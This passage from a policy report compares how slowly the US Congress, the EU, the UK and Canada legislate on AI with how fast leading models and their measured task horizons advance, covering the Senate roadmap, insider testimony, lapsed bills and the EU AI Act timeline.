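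That plan was the working group's roadmap of 15 May 2024, a 31-page document based on the forums. Its firmest recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a figure the four senators took from an earlier national commission. They also supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and named several bills they liked, mostly on research and training.

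The passages on safety were much more tentative. The senators encouraged companies to test their models and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. Almost ten months after Amodei had asked for compulsory tests, they encouraged committees to develop an "analytical framework" for deciding when the law should require a test before release. They also asked committees to define AGI, estimate its likelihood and the size of the risk, and then develop a policy. The roadmap did not include the licences or oversight body that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed.

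In the roadmap, the senators favoured rules based on what a system can do, updated regularly as the technology changes, which was close to Altman's preference in May 2023. Melissa Hopkins, a health security specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told Frazier (*The Road to Regulating AI*, 2024) that this was better than relying on a proxy such as computing power. She wished the senators had addressed who is liable when a model with dangerous biological capabilities causes harm.

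IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, welcomed the roadmap, but most civil society groups did not. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who had been a guest at the first forum, called it "scant on details", according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). Kak and Myers West, who led the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that the proposals could not replace enforceable law and that time to pass it was running out. Schumer replied that the roadmap was meant to inform committees, which he expected to produce bipartisan legislation that could pass before the end of the year. He had said the previous November that AI legislation was "months, not days, not years" away.

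### Former insiders testify

Blumenthal held his sixth and last AI hearing of the Congress on 17 September 2024, seven weeks before the election. This time he invited people who had left the large companies. Helen Toner had left OpenAI's nonprofit board in November 2023 after its failed attempt to remove Altman, and William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years. Margaret Mitchell had been a research scientist at Google. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, advised a California group on technology and democracy.

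In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) focused on a gap she saw between what people said inside the leading AI companies and what people said elsewhere, which was widest on AGI. She told the senators that the companies treated building AGI as a serious goal, and that some of their staff thought it could be one to three years away. Altman had been much vaguer before the same subcommittee in May 2023, and Toner's testimony let senators compare his public estimate with what people in the industry were telling one another.

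Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, said that for long periods he or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. "Security was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI," he told the senators, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024). Senators could have asked OpenAI for records to test this claim, but they could not have tested a forecast about rogue AI that way. The claim was also relevant to Amodei's 2023 request that Congress secure the models on companies' servers.

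Saunders said he had resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He expected the company to say it was improving, but he doubted it would be ready in time. He blamed an industry-wide incentive to deploy quickly, according to TechTarget, and asked for tests before and after deployment, a duty to share the results, and protection for whistleblowers. Altman had already supported testing and audits. Whistleblower protection mattered more to someone in Saunders's position, because employees often learn of problems before auditors do.

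Harris said that companies called for regulation in public while technology lobbyists arrived "with the goal of killing or hobbling every piece of legislation related to AI". *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*, a report on the hearing, also describes his argument that the companies would gain from one national law, since they would otherwise face 50 different state laws. The lobbying he described would explain how Congress could fail to write the rules that executives asked for, but the quoted remarks do not connect a particular lobbyist to a particular bill.

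Mitchell had already taken part in the fourth Insight Forum, a two-hour session with 16 guests. When Miller's publication asked her what else the forum should have covered, she replied "EVERYTHING". She wanted more time on whether people had consented to the use of their data and on how to measure data scientifically. She also hoped for rules to protect individuals, since corporations were already good at protecting themselves.

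Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by an attendee, reports that the four witnesses insisted it was not too late to act. But the 118th Congress had little time left, since its bills would expire in January and most members were about to go home to campaign.

### Where the bills stopped

The licensing plan never reached a committee vote. Three narrower bills show how far AI legislation got, and each stopped for a different reason.

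In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican and the party's senior member on the Commerce Committee, objected. The sponsors then needed a committee to take up the bill and leaders to give it floor time, but neither happened.

The second bill concerned the 2024 election, the only danger for which Altman, in May 2023, had given a firm date. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates in political advertisements. Klobuchar introduced it in September 2023 with Hawley, the Democrat Chris Coons and the Republican Susan Collins, and Microsoft endorsed it. Klobuchar chaired the committee that handled elections, so the bill did not face the usual obstacle of an unwilling chair, but she said in November that she needed more sponsors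 before the committee might mark it up. The committee approved the bill in May 2024. Republicans blocked her attempt that summer to pass it by unanimous consent, and it had not become law by the election. Some of the resistance to such bills came from worries about free speech. At the fifth forum, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that a related proposal for labelling AI content might cover something as harmless as automatic captions on a campaign video.

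The third, the Future of AI Innovation Act, came closest to addressing frontier models. It would have given a legal basis to the US AI Safety Institute, a small government body that tests advanced models and works on standards for them. The standards would have been voluntary, so the bill was much weaker than a licensing requirement. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced it in April 2024, among them Young, one of the forum hosts, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee. The committee approved it on 31 July. The full Senate never voted on it, although Schumer, who largely controlled the Senate's agenda, had praised part of the bill in his roadmap. The sponsors had to reintroduce it in the next Congress, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* shows.

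According to Hickok and Rotenberg, Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Republicans did object on the floor to the first two bills, but party division explains less about the failure of the third, which had Republican sponsors and a committee's approval. Klobuchar also had Republican support for a broader accountability bill, which she introduced in November 2023 with John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican. Vote Smart's *Klobuchar, Thune, Commerce Committee Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023) lists the bill's aims as risk-based guardrails, transparency and corporate accountability. Like the others, the bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

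### The executive order

On 30 October 2023, two days before the third and fourth forums, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. Its most direct requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report to the government on the training, their protections against theft of the finished model, and the results of their safety tests. The order also told agencies to write guidance on testing, and the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute soon afterwards.

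The order gave the government a right to see some of the test results that witnesses had wanted regulators to see. The government could not refuse a licence or stop a release, because only Congress could create such powers. Much of the rest of the order assigned work to agencies. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, a guest at the fourth forum, called it "still at a very high level" in most respects. The Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, noted at the ninth forum that intelligence and defence bodies were exempt from some of the order's safeguards.

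The order also had opponents in the Republican-controlled House. In March 2024 an oversight subcommittee held a hearing titled *White House Overreach on AI*. Republicans promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal the order, and Donald Trump won the election. Repealing a statute would have required a vote of both chambers, probably with 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Trump revoked the order alone on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the duty to report safety tests ended with it.

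## How long a law takes and how long a leading AI model leads

The AI bills of the 118th Congress lapsed in January 2025 along with thousands of others. Few bills on any subject become law, so the failure of the AI bills means little without a comparison to the usual failure rate.

### How many bills become law

Members of the 118th Congress introduced 19,315 measures and completed 275, according to the legislative database LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*. The official list in the Congressional Record's *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) numbers the laws up to 274, or 1.4 percent of the measures introduced. A bill's chances were slightly better, because the total includes resolutions that state one chamber's opinion and cannot become law. Bills made up 5,744 of the 7,121 measures introduced in 2024. If the proportion was the same in 2023, about 1.8 percent of bills became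 law.

That rate is low even for Congress. *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing* (2024) gives a rate of roughly 3 percent for the five Congresses from 2009 to early 2019. The 118th Congress enacted fewer bills than any other since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024), which cites divided government and infighting among House Republicans, who removed their own speaker.

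A count of laws can mislead because Congress now passes longer ones. The 108th Congress (2003–2004) enacted 498 public laws totaling 6,923 pages, while the 117th (2021–2022) enacted 362 totaling 8,742 pages, according to Brookings' *Congressional Workload, 80th-117th Congresses, 1947-2022* (2024). The 117th's page total was the highest of any Congress from 1947 to 2022, although Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) attributes some of the pages to pandemic spending.

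Some bills also become law as part of other bills. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024), an academic research group, tracked the Senate bills of the 115th Congress that got past committee. Of these, 24 percent became law on their own and 7 percent as text in other laws. Another 20 percent passed the Senate but did not become law, and 49 percent never passed the Senate. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which got past committee but never reached a vote of the full Senate, had the most common outcome.

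Members of the 118th Congress introduced more than 150 bills about AI (the exact total depends on what counts as an AI bill), and none became law on its own. At a rate of 1.8 percent, 150 bills would have produced two or three laws. The difference between that and zero is too small to show that Congress was more reluctant to legislate on AI than on other subjects.

State legislatures do better than Congress. In 2025 state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131, or about 12 percent, according to a technology trade group's count cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group wants a single national standard, so a high count helps its case, but the states would be well ahead of Congress even if the count were much too high.

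### How long a successful bill takes

Congress passes most of its laws late in its two-year term. On average, only 13.4 percent of a Congress's laws are enacted by its first August recess, according to the Pew Research Center. The 118th Congress was an extreme case, with at least 237 of its 274 laws enacted in its second year. Law number 159 was the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024. The 115 laws numbered after it, 42 percent of the total, therefore became law on that day or later.

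The same list gives a rough idea of how long a bill takes to become law. It includes 80 laws from the second session that began as Senate bills. The Senate numbers its bills in order of introduction, so we can use the numbers to estimate when each was introduced. Senators introduced 56 of the 80 in 2023, and half of them by July of that year. A wait of about a year is ordinary for a bill that succeeds. The list leaves out the few laws enacted in 2023, which necessarily took less than a year.

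Bills introduced late in a Congress also have less time to pass. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers of the largest AI models, on 23 July 2026, when the 119th Congress had 164 days left. That Congress had enacted 101 laws in its first 534 days, according to Legis1, a website about Congress. Legis1 said the 119th might still pass more laws than the 118th, but it also reports that earlier Congresses nearly doubled their totals after that point, which would bring the 119th to only about 200.

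Some proposals wait much longer. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, asked Congress for a general privacy law. Facebook launched four years later, and the iPhone seven years later. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Congress held hearings and considered dozens of bills over two decades without passing such a law. In its 2024 AI roadmap, the Senate working group was still asking for a comprehensive privacy law.

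### What Congress enacted on AI

Congress passed several AI provisions after hearing the warnings of 2023. The table lists the main ones that became law between the May 2023 hearing and the end of 2025, each with the most similar request from the 2023 hearings.

| Law | Signed | What it did on AI | Nearest request from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence authorization act for 2024 | 22 December 2023 | Rewards for finding flaws in AI models the military uses; a prize contest for tools that detect or watermark AI output | Blumenthal's call for labels, at the level of research |
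| Spending act for 2024 | 9 March 2024 | Up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute | Amodei's call for money for the science of testing |
| Defence authorization act for 2025 | 23 December 2024 | A statement that AI should not weaken the safeguards on nuclear weapons, including the need for human action to use them | Blumenthal's call for limits on nuclear uses |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | 19 May 2025 | A ban on publishing intimate images of people without consent, including AI-generated ones; a duty on platforms to remove them | None directly; close to Montgomery's rules for particular uses |
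| Defence authorization act for 2026 | 18 December 2025 | Security requirements for AI the military buys; a Pentagon committee on advanced AI, including AGI; limits on US investment in Chinese AI | Amodei's call to secure the AI supply chain |

None of these laws met the main requests. A company could still release a frontier model without a licence, a government test or an independent audit, and no regulator could order it to withdraw one. By Russell's figures, AGI start-ups were receiving $10 billion every month, a thousand times the $10 million for the AI Safety Institute.

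Three of the five are annual defence acts, to which members can attach other proposals. The committees that write these acts mainly oversee the military, so most of their AI provisions are instructions to the Defense Department. The security requirements in the 2026 act may have a wider effect, since a company that sells a model to the military could protect the same model for its other customers.

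In late 2026, members of Congress were again trying to use the year-end defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some wanted it to include stricter controls on chip exports after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argued for adding safeguards on military AI to the same bill. Congress still had no comprehensive AI law on 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described the states as filling the gap.

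The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the exception, a separate law that applies to private companies. It gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown, and the FTC enforces this rule. Ted Cruz, who had blocked Hawley's Section 230 bill in December 2023, introduced the act with Klobuchar in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the 118th Congress ended before the House voted on it. The sponsors reintroduced it on 16 January 2025. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it 123 days after its reintroduction and eleven months after the first version was introduced.

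Few members wanted to oppose a bill with identifiable victims, many of them teenagers. The sponsors also avoided the hardest problems in the licensing plan, which were defining a dangerous model and creating an agency, because the act punishes publishing an image, whichever model produced it. The act's success is therefore weak evidence that Congress could have passed a law on frontier models as quickly.

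### How long a model stays in the lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each language model. It counts a model as a leader if it scores higher than every earlier model, and the lead lasts until a higher-scoring model comes out.

GPT-4 took the lead on 14 March 2023, two months before Altman testified, and kept it for 352 days, the longest lead in Epoch's data. All three of Blumenthal's 2023 AI hearings took place during that period. GPT-4 was still leading in September 2023, when Blumenthal and Hawley used it as their only example of a "sophisticated" model. Less than six months later, it lost the lead to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

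Since then the lead has changed hands much more often. From February 2024 to June 2026, Epoch counted 17 leading models, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The average was also about seven weeks, so a few unusual cases do not explain the result. The longest lead was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

If each leading model held the lead for seven weeks, about 15 would lead during a two-year Congress, and about seven would lead in the time it takes to pass a bill that needs a year to become law. The lead changed less often during the 118th Congress than this calculation suggests because GPT-4 led for so long. By Epoch's dates, at least six models held the lead between March 2023 and January 2025.

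Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, however small the difference. At the time of its analysis, the leader was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, with 161.29 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.00. The uncertainty in each score spans more than ten points, so the tests could not reliably distinguish the two models, and a slightly different result would have added another change of leader. Epoch says that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several leads. It also recalculates old scores as it adds tests and models.

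Sometimes the new leading model comes from the same company as the old one, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini. A regulator supervising OpenAI would have had a new model to examine but would have dealt with the same firm and probably many of the same staff.

### How fast the length of tasks is growing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure closer to what the systems can do in practice. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the tasks to a model. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

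In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. That is about a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling roughly every five months. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Even if GPT-5's value fell by the full 20 percent, it would still be 49 times GPT-4's.

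Doubling times vary with the period and the method. METR found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, but 89 days from 2024 on. Later estimates are about four months. Anthropic gives that figure in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reports 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using METR's stricter measure, which requires a model to succeed 80 percent of the time.

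If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}.$$

For example, a doubling time of four months gives six doublings in two years, and $2^6 = 64$.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | In two years (one Congress) | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 17-fold | about 300-fold | about 5,000-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold |
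| 7 months | about 3-fold | about 11-fold | about 35-fold |

These factors are extrapolated from a past trend rather than measured, and they depend heavily on the doubling time, as the two-year column shows. Even at the slowest rate, systems would be able to handle tasks about three times as long by the time an ordinary successful bill became law. The three-year column matches the length of a proposed federal limit on state AI laws. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

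The starting point is also uncertain. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set has too few long tasks. A horizon 64 times as long would be 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work. To test that prediction, METR would need many tasks that take a skilled person months, and would have to pay people to do them for comparison. Its tests could become inadequate for measuring new models before Congress finished a bill about those models.

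### Why a law need not match the pace of releases

A new leading model does not necessarily create a new danger. Epoch's score measures performance on tests, many of them in mathematics, programming and science, and a small rise may not affect whether someone can use the model to build a weapon. METR's horizon better indicates what a system could do on its own, but a system that fails half the time on day-long software jobs may be of little use for some harmful tasks and more than good enough for others. Amodei's warning about biological weapons concerned whether a model could supply missing steps, and one release might change that even if ten others did not.

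The danger can also grow even if no new model takes the lead. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, as Meta did with LLaMA, people can modify it for years. Releasing new models more slowly would not affect those already in circulation.

A legislature also does not need to write a new law for every model. Biden based his 2023 reporting rule for AI companies on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950. Someone who knowingly publishes a fake intimate image breaks the TAKE IT DOWN Act no matter which model made it. A law written in terms of harms or duties can apply to models that did not exist when Congress passed it, just as a law against fraud covers fraud by email.

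The details of a law go out of date faster than its purpose. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the FRONTIER Act used the same threshold almost three years later. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put the leading model of August 2025 below the threshold. Its equally tentative estimate for Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is 5 × 10²⁶, well above the threshold, although Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5 on Epoch's tests. Altman had warned senators about this problem in May 2023.

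Comparing the speed of lawmaking with the speed of model releases is therefore fair for details such as this threshold or a list of required tests, which go out of date as models change. The comparison is much less relevant to a duty to report accidents or a right to sue. The year or so that a bill usually takes matters there mainly because people lack these protections until it passes.

### Thirteen days in 2008 and eight in 2020

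Congress can also pass very large laws in under two weeks. On 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a three-page proposal to spend $700 billion on banks' bad mortgage assets. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell 778 points that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October and the House followed on 3 October. President George W. Bush signed it the same day, 13 days after Paulson's proposal.

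The pandemic relief law of 2020, the CARES Act, took eight days. Mitch McConnell, the Republican Senate leader, introduced his version on 19 March. Democrats twice blocked it while the two sides bargained. The Senate then passed a compromise worth about $2 trillion by 96 votes to 0, the House approved it by voice vote, and Trump signed it on 27 March.

In both cases the harm had already begun. Members could see banks failing in 2008, and the government reported 3.3 million new unemployment claims in a single week the day before the House voted in 2020. Blumenthal had asked Congress to act on AI before the risks became real, which meant relying on witnesses' forecasts that ranged from two years to several decades ahead.

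The leaders of both parties wanted a law and negotiated the text directly with the Treasury, without waiting for committees to mark up a bill. To save more time, they put the text into unrelated bills that the House had already passed. The 2008 rescue went into a bill on mental health insurance from March 2007, and the CARES Act went into a bill on a health insurance tax from January 2019. Counted from the introduction of those original bills, both laws took more than a year. A few of the Senate bills in the 2024 list could have had similar histories, so the one-year estimate for an ordinary law may be a little too long.

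Both laws worked mainly by spending money through institutions that already existed. In 2020 the tax authority sent payments to households, and state offices paid higher unemployment benefits. The 2008 law also gave the Treasury wide discretion. Paulson had asked for the money to buy mortgage assets, but eleven days after Bush signed the law, the Treasury announced it would buy bank shares instead, which required no new vote.

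The licensing plan of 2023 had few of these advantages. Congress would have had to set up a new regulator, give it power over private companies and decide which models needed a licence, a question that Ossoff and Dally could not settle at the September hearing. The president could not simply release money, because the plan depended on experts the government had not yet hired. Adding money for testing to an urgent spending law would have been much easier, and the $10 million for the AI Safety Institute passed that way.

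The parties did not always cooperate in an emergency. According to the Pew Research Center, the Congress that passed the CARES Act in eight days spent months in a standoff over another $900 billion of economic relief, and passed it only after the November election. The pandemic was still spreading, but the party leaders no longer agreed on how much to spend or on what.

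## What parliaments outside the United States heard and enacted

The European Union had been writing an AI law for two years when Altman first testified in Washington, and that law took effect in August 2024. Committees in the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia have heard many of the same warnings as Congress, but none of those three countries had enacted a law on frontier models by early December 2026.

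### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes nearly all EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend the proposal and must agree on a single text. The Commission proposed an AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few, impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and set few or no rules for the rest. Montgomery later asked the US Senate to take much the same approach.

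OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the EU AI Act was proposed. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators. The proposed rules depended on how an AI system is used, so a general-purpose chatbot did not fit them. Hirono later raised this problem with Montgomery.

The Council responded in late 2022 by extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the hard questions to the Commission. In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all. On 11 May the responsible committees agreed on separate duties for companies that make foundation models, which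 developers can adapt to many tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023). Altman testified in Washington five days later, so the Senate hearings cannot have prompted the committees' decision.

### Private meetings in Brussels

The European Parliament's committees also hold public hearings, but the best evidence on who reached the people writing the act concerns private meetings. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counts 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered in 2023, up to mid-October. Of these, 185 were with companies or trade associations, and about one in ten were with civil society groups. Senior Commission officials had 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry and one with academics. Industry had a larger share of these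 meetings than of the witnesses at Blumenthal's first five public hearings.

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that this access explains why the Parliament gave up the high-risk label. The timing fits, since meetings peaked in March 2023. But Voss and others had their own objections, and a count of meetings does not show what changed anyone's mind. The Parliament also kept some foundation-model duties that companies continued to oppose.

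The group's documents are more useful for comparing what companies asked for in Brussels and in Washington. Shortly before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI urged EU officials to regulate applications and not the technology. Six months later, Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system based on models' capabilities. He then said of the EU's draft rules that OpenAI would "try to comply, but if we can't comply we will cease operating" there, a threat he later withdrew. The two positions do not directly contradict each other, because the EU's rules would cover the models of 2023, which Altman did not want to license.

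Microsoft's requests are harder to reconcile with its testimony. During the final negotiations, in the second half of 2023, it asked EU governments to remove references to independent experts from the rules on foundation models. That September, Smith told Blumenthal's subcommittee that he supported licences, which under the senators' framework would have come with independent audits. The US government had also suggested edits in August, including one that would have required the experts to be only "sufficiently" independent.

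The Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text in private meetings known as trilogues. France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged the Parliament's version. France hoped to build its own AI industry around Mistral AI, a start-up founded in spring 2023. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

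### What the act requires, and when

Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the Commission can change. It is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and, by Epoch's estimate, low enough to cover GPT-5.

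These duties come closer to what Amodei and Altman asked of Congress than any US federal law does. They are still weaker than the licensing plan, because a company does not need permission before releasing a model and may do the testing itself.

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
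| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those makers; duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys (originally 2 August 2027) |

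The Commission therefore could not fine the maker of a general-purpose model until three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and almost two years and eight months after the negotiators reached their deal.

The high-risk duties were delayed partly because technical standards were late. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the act. The Commission asked the EU's standards bodies in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and published the first standard in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It pointed companies to a code of practice, which does not carry the same legal presumption.

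### The 2026 amendment

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone the high-risk duties. The Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. The amendment was completed in about eight months, roughly a fifth of the time the original act needed.

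The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed parts of the AI Act. Its preamble attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and national authorities that were slow to start. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that Brussels only bought itself time. The delay has since become part of the wider argument about legislating early. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another delay, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards appear.

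The amendment kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule and strengthened enforcement. The Commission's AI Office can now carry out inspections, demand information and impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover while a breach continues, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Legislators also used the amendment to ban AI systems that produce intimate images without consent, after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. As with the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States, they moved quickly on a harm with identifiable victims. The EU's ban applies at an earlier stage than the US law, covering companies that sell a system designed to make such images or fail to take reasonable precautions against this use, as well as the people who use such a system.

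### What the Parliament gains from the Commission's role

When ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament already had a complete draft law, and the Commission had an interest in seeing it pass. Members could add rules for general-purpose models to a proposal that was already moving. Blumenthal and Hawley had only an outline in 2023, and no institution was responsible for advancing it.

The arrangement also limits the Parliament, whose members cannot introduce a bill themselves. They can formally ask the Commission for a proposal, and the Commission must give its reasons if it refuses. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal, and in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw one for a separate law on liability for harm caused by AI. The EU therefore has no equivalent of the new right to sue that Hawley wanted, although members of the Parliament had been working on one. The Commission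 also started the process that postponed the high-risk duties.

### The United Kingdom: many reports and no bill

British members of Parliament heard a warning that AI could cause human extinction before US senators did. In January 2023 Michael Cohen, a researcher at Oxford, told the House of Commons committee on science and technology that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The committee's interim report, published that August, recommended a narrowly focused AI bill. It wanted the government to announce the bill in November's King's Speech, which lists planned laws at the start of a parliamentary session, because it saw this as the last chance before a general election. The government did not announce one and said it would not rush to legislate.

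The government preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, without a new law or a dedicated agency, and justified this as flexible and good for innovation. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, which reported this justification, questioned at the time whether the approach would give businesses enough certainty.

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had heard 41 witnesses, took a different view of how urgent the danger was. It reported that a catastrophe caused by large language models was unlikely within three years, and it thought the government was paying too much attention to distant risks. Like the other committee, it still saw a case for some binding rules, and it recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

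The Labour Party won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, the government said it would seek to legislate, but its list of bills did not include one on AI. More than two years later, it had not introduced the promised legislation.

Members without a government post have introduced several bills. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, got a bill to create a central AI authority through the Lords in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election. He introduced it again in 2025. As of autumn 2026, the latest of these bills was the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support, because ministers control most of the debating time in the Commons.

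### The duty to reply

In Britain, select committees examine a subject or a government department. They are separate from the committees that amend bills, so their recommendations have no legal force. By convention, though, the government replies to their reports, normally within two months.

The government's reply to the Communications and Digital Committee's later report on AI and copyright gave the committee a written position to criticise, which Blumenthal never got from the executive branch after his hearings. In May 2026 the government confirmed that it no longer favoured letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. It had announced this change of position in March, so the reply may not have caused it. The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, welcomed the change in the committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*. She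 also wanted the law to make developers disclose their training sources, but the government offered only to develop "best practice".

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill on 14 September 2026. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee wrote that UK regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop the release, and that developers work with the government's AI Security Institute only if they choose to. It wanted a single regulator with the power to test systems before release and to stop their release. It also recommended restrictions on developing very powerful systems such as AGI.

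Not every witness agreed that the law was inadequate. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). But that answer covers only data protection, and the committee's main complaint was about gaps between the fields that regulators cover.

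Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, accused the government of lacking urgency. He said a wait-and-see approach to such a fast-moving industry would mean noticing the growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026.

### Canada's failed act

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, and allowed a minister to order audits and stop the use of a dangerous system. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, which the government expected to take about two years.

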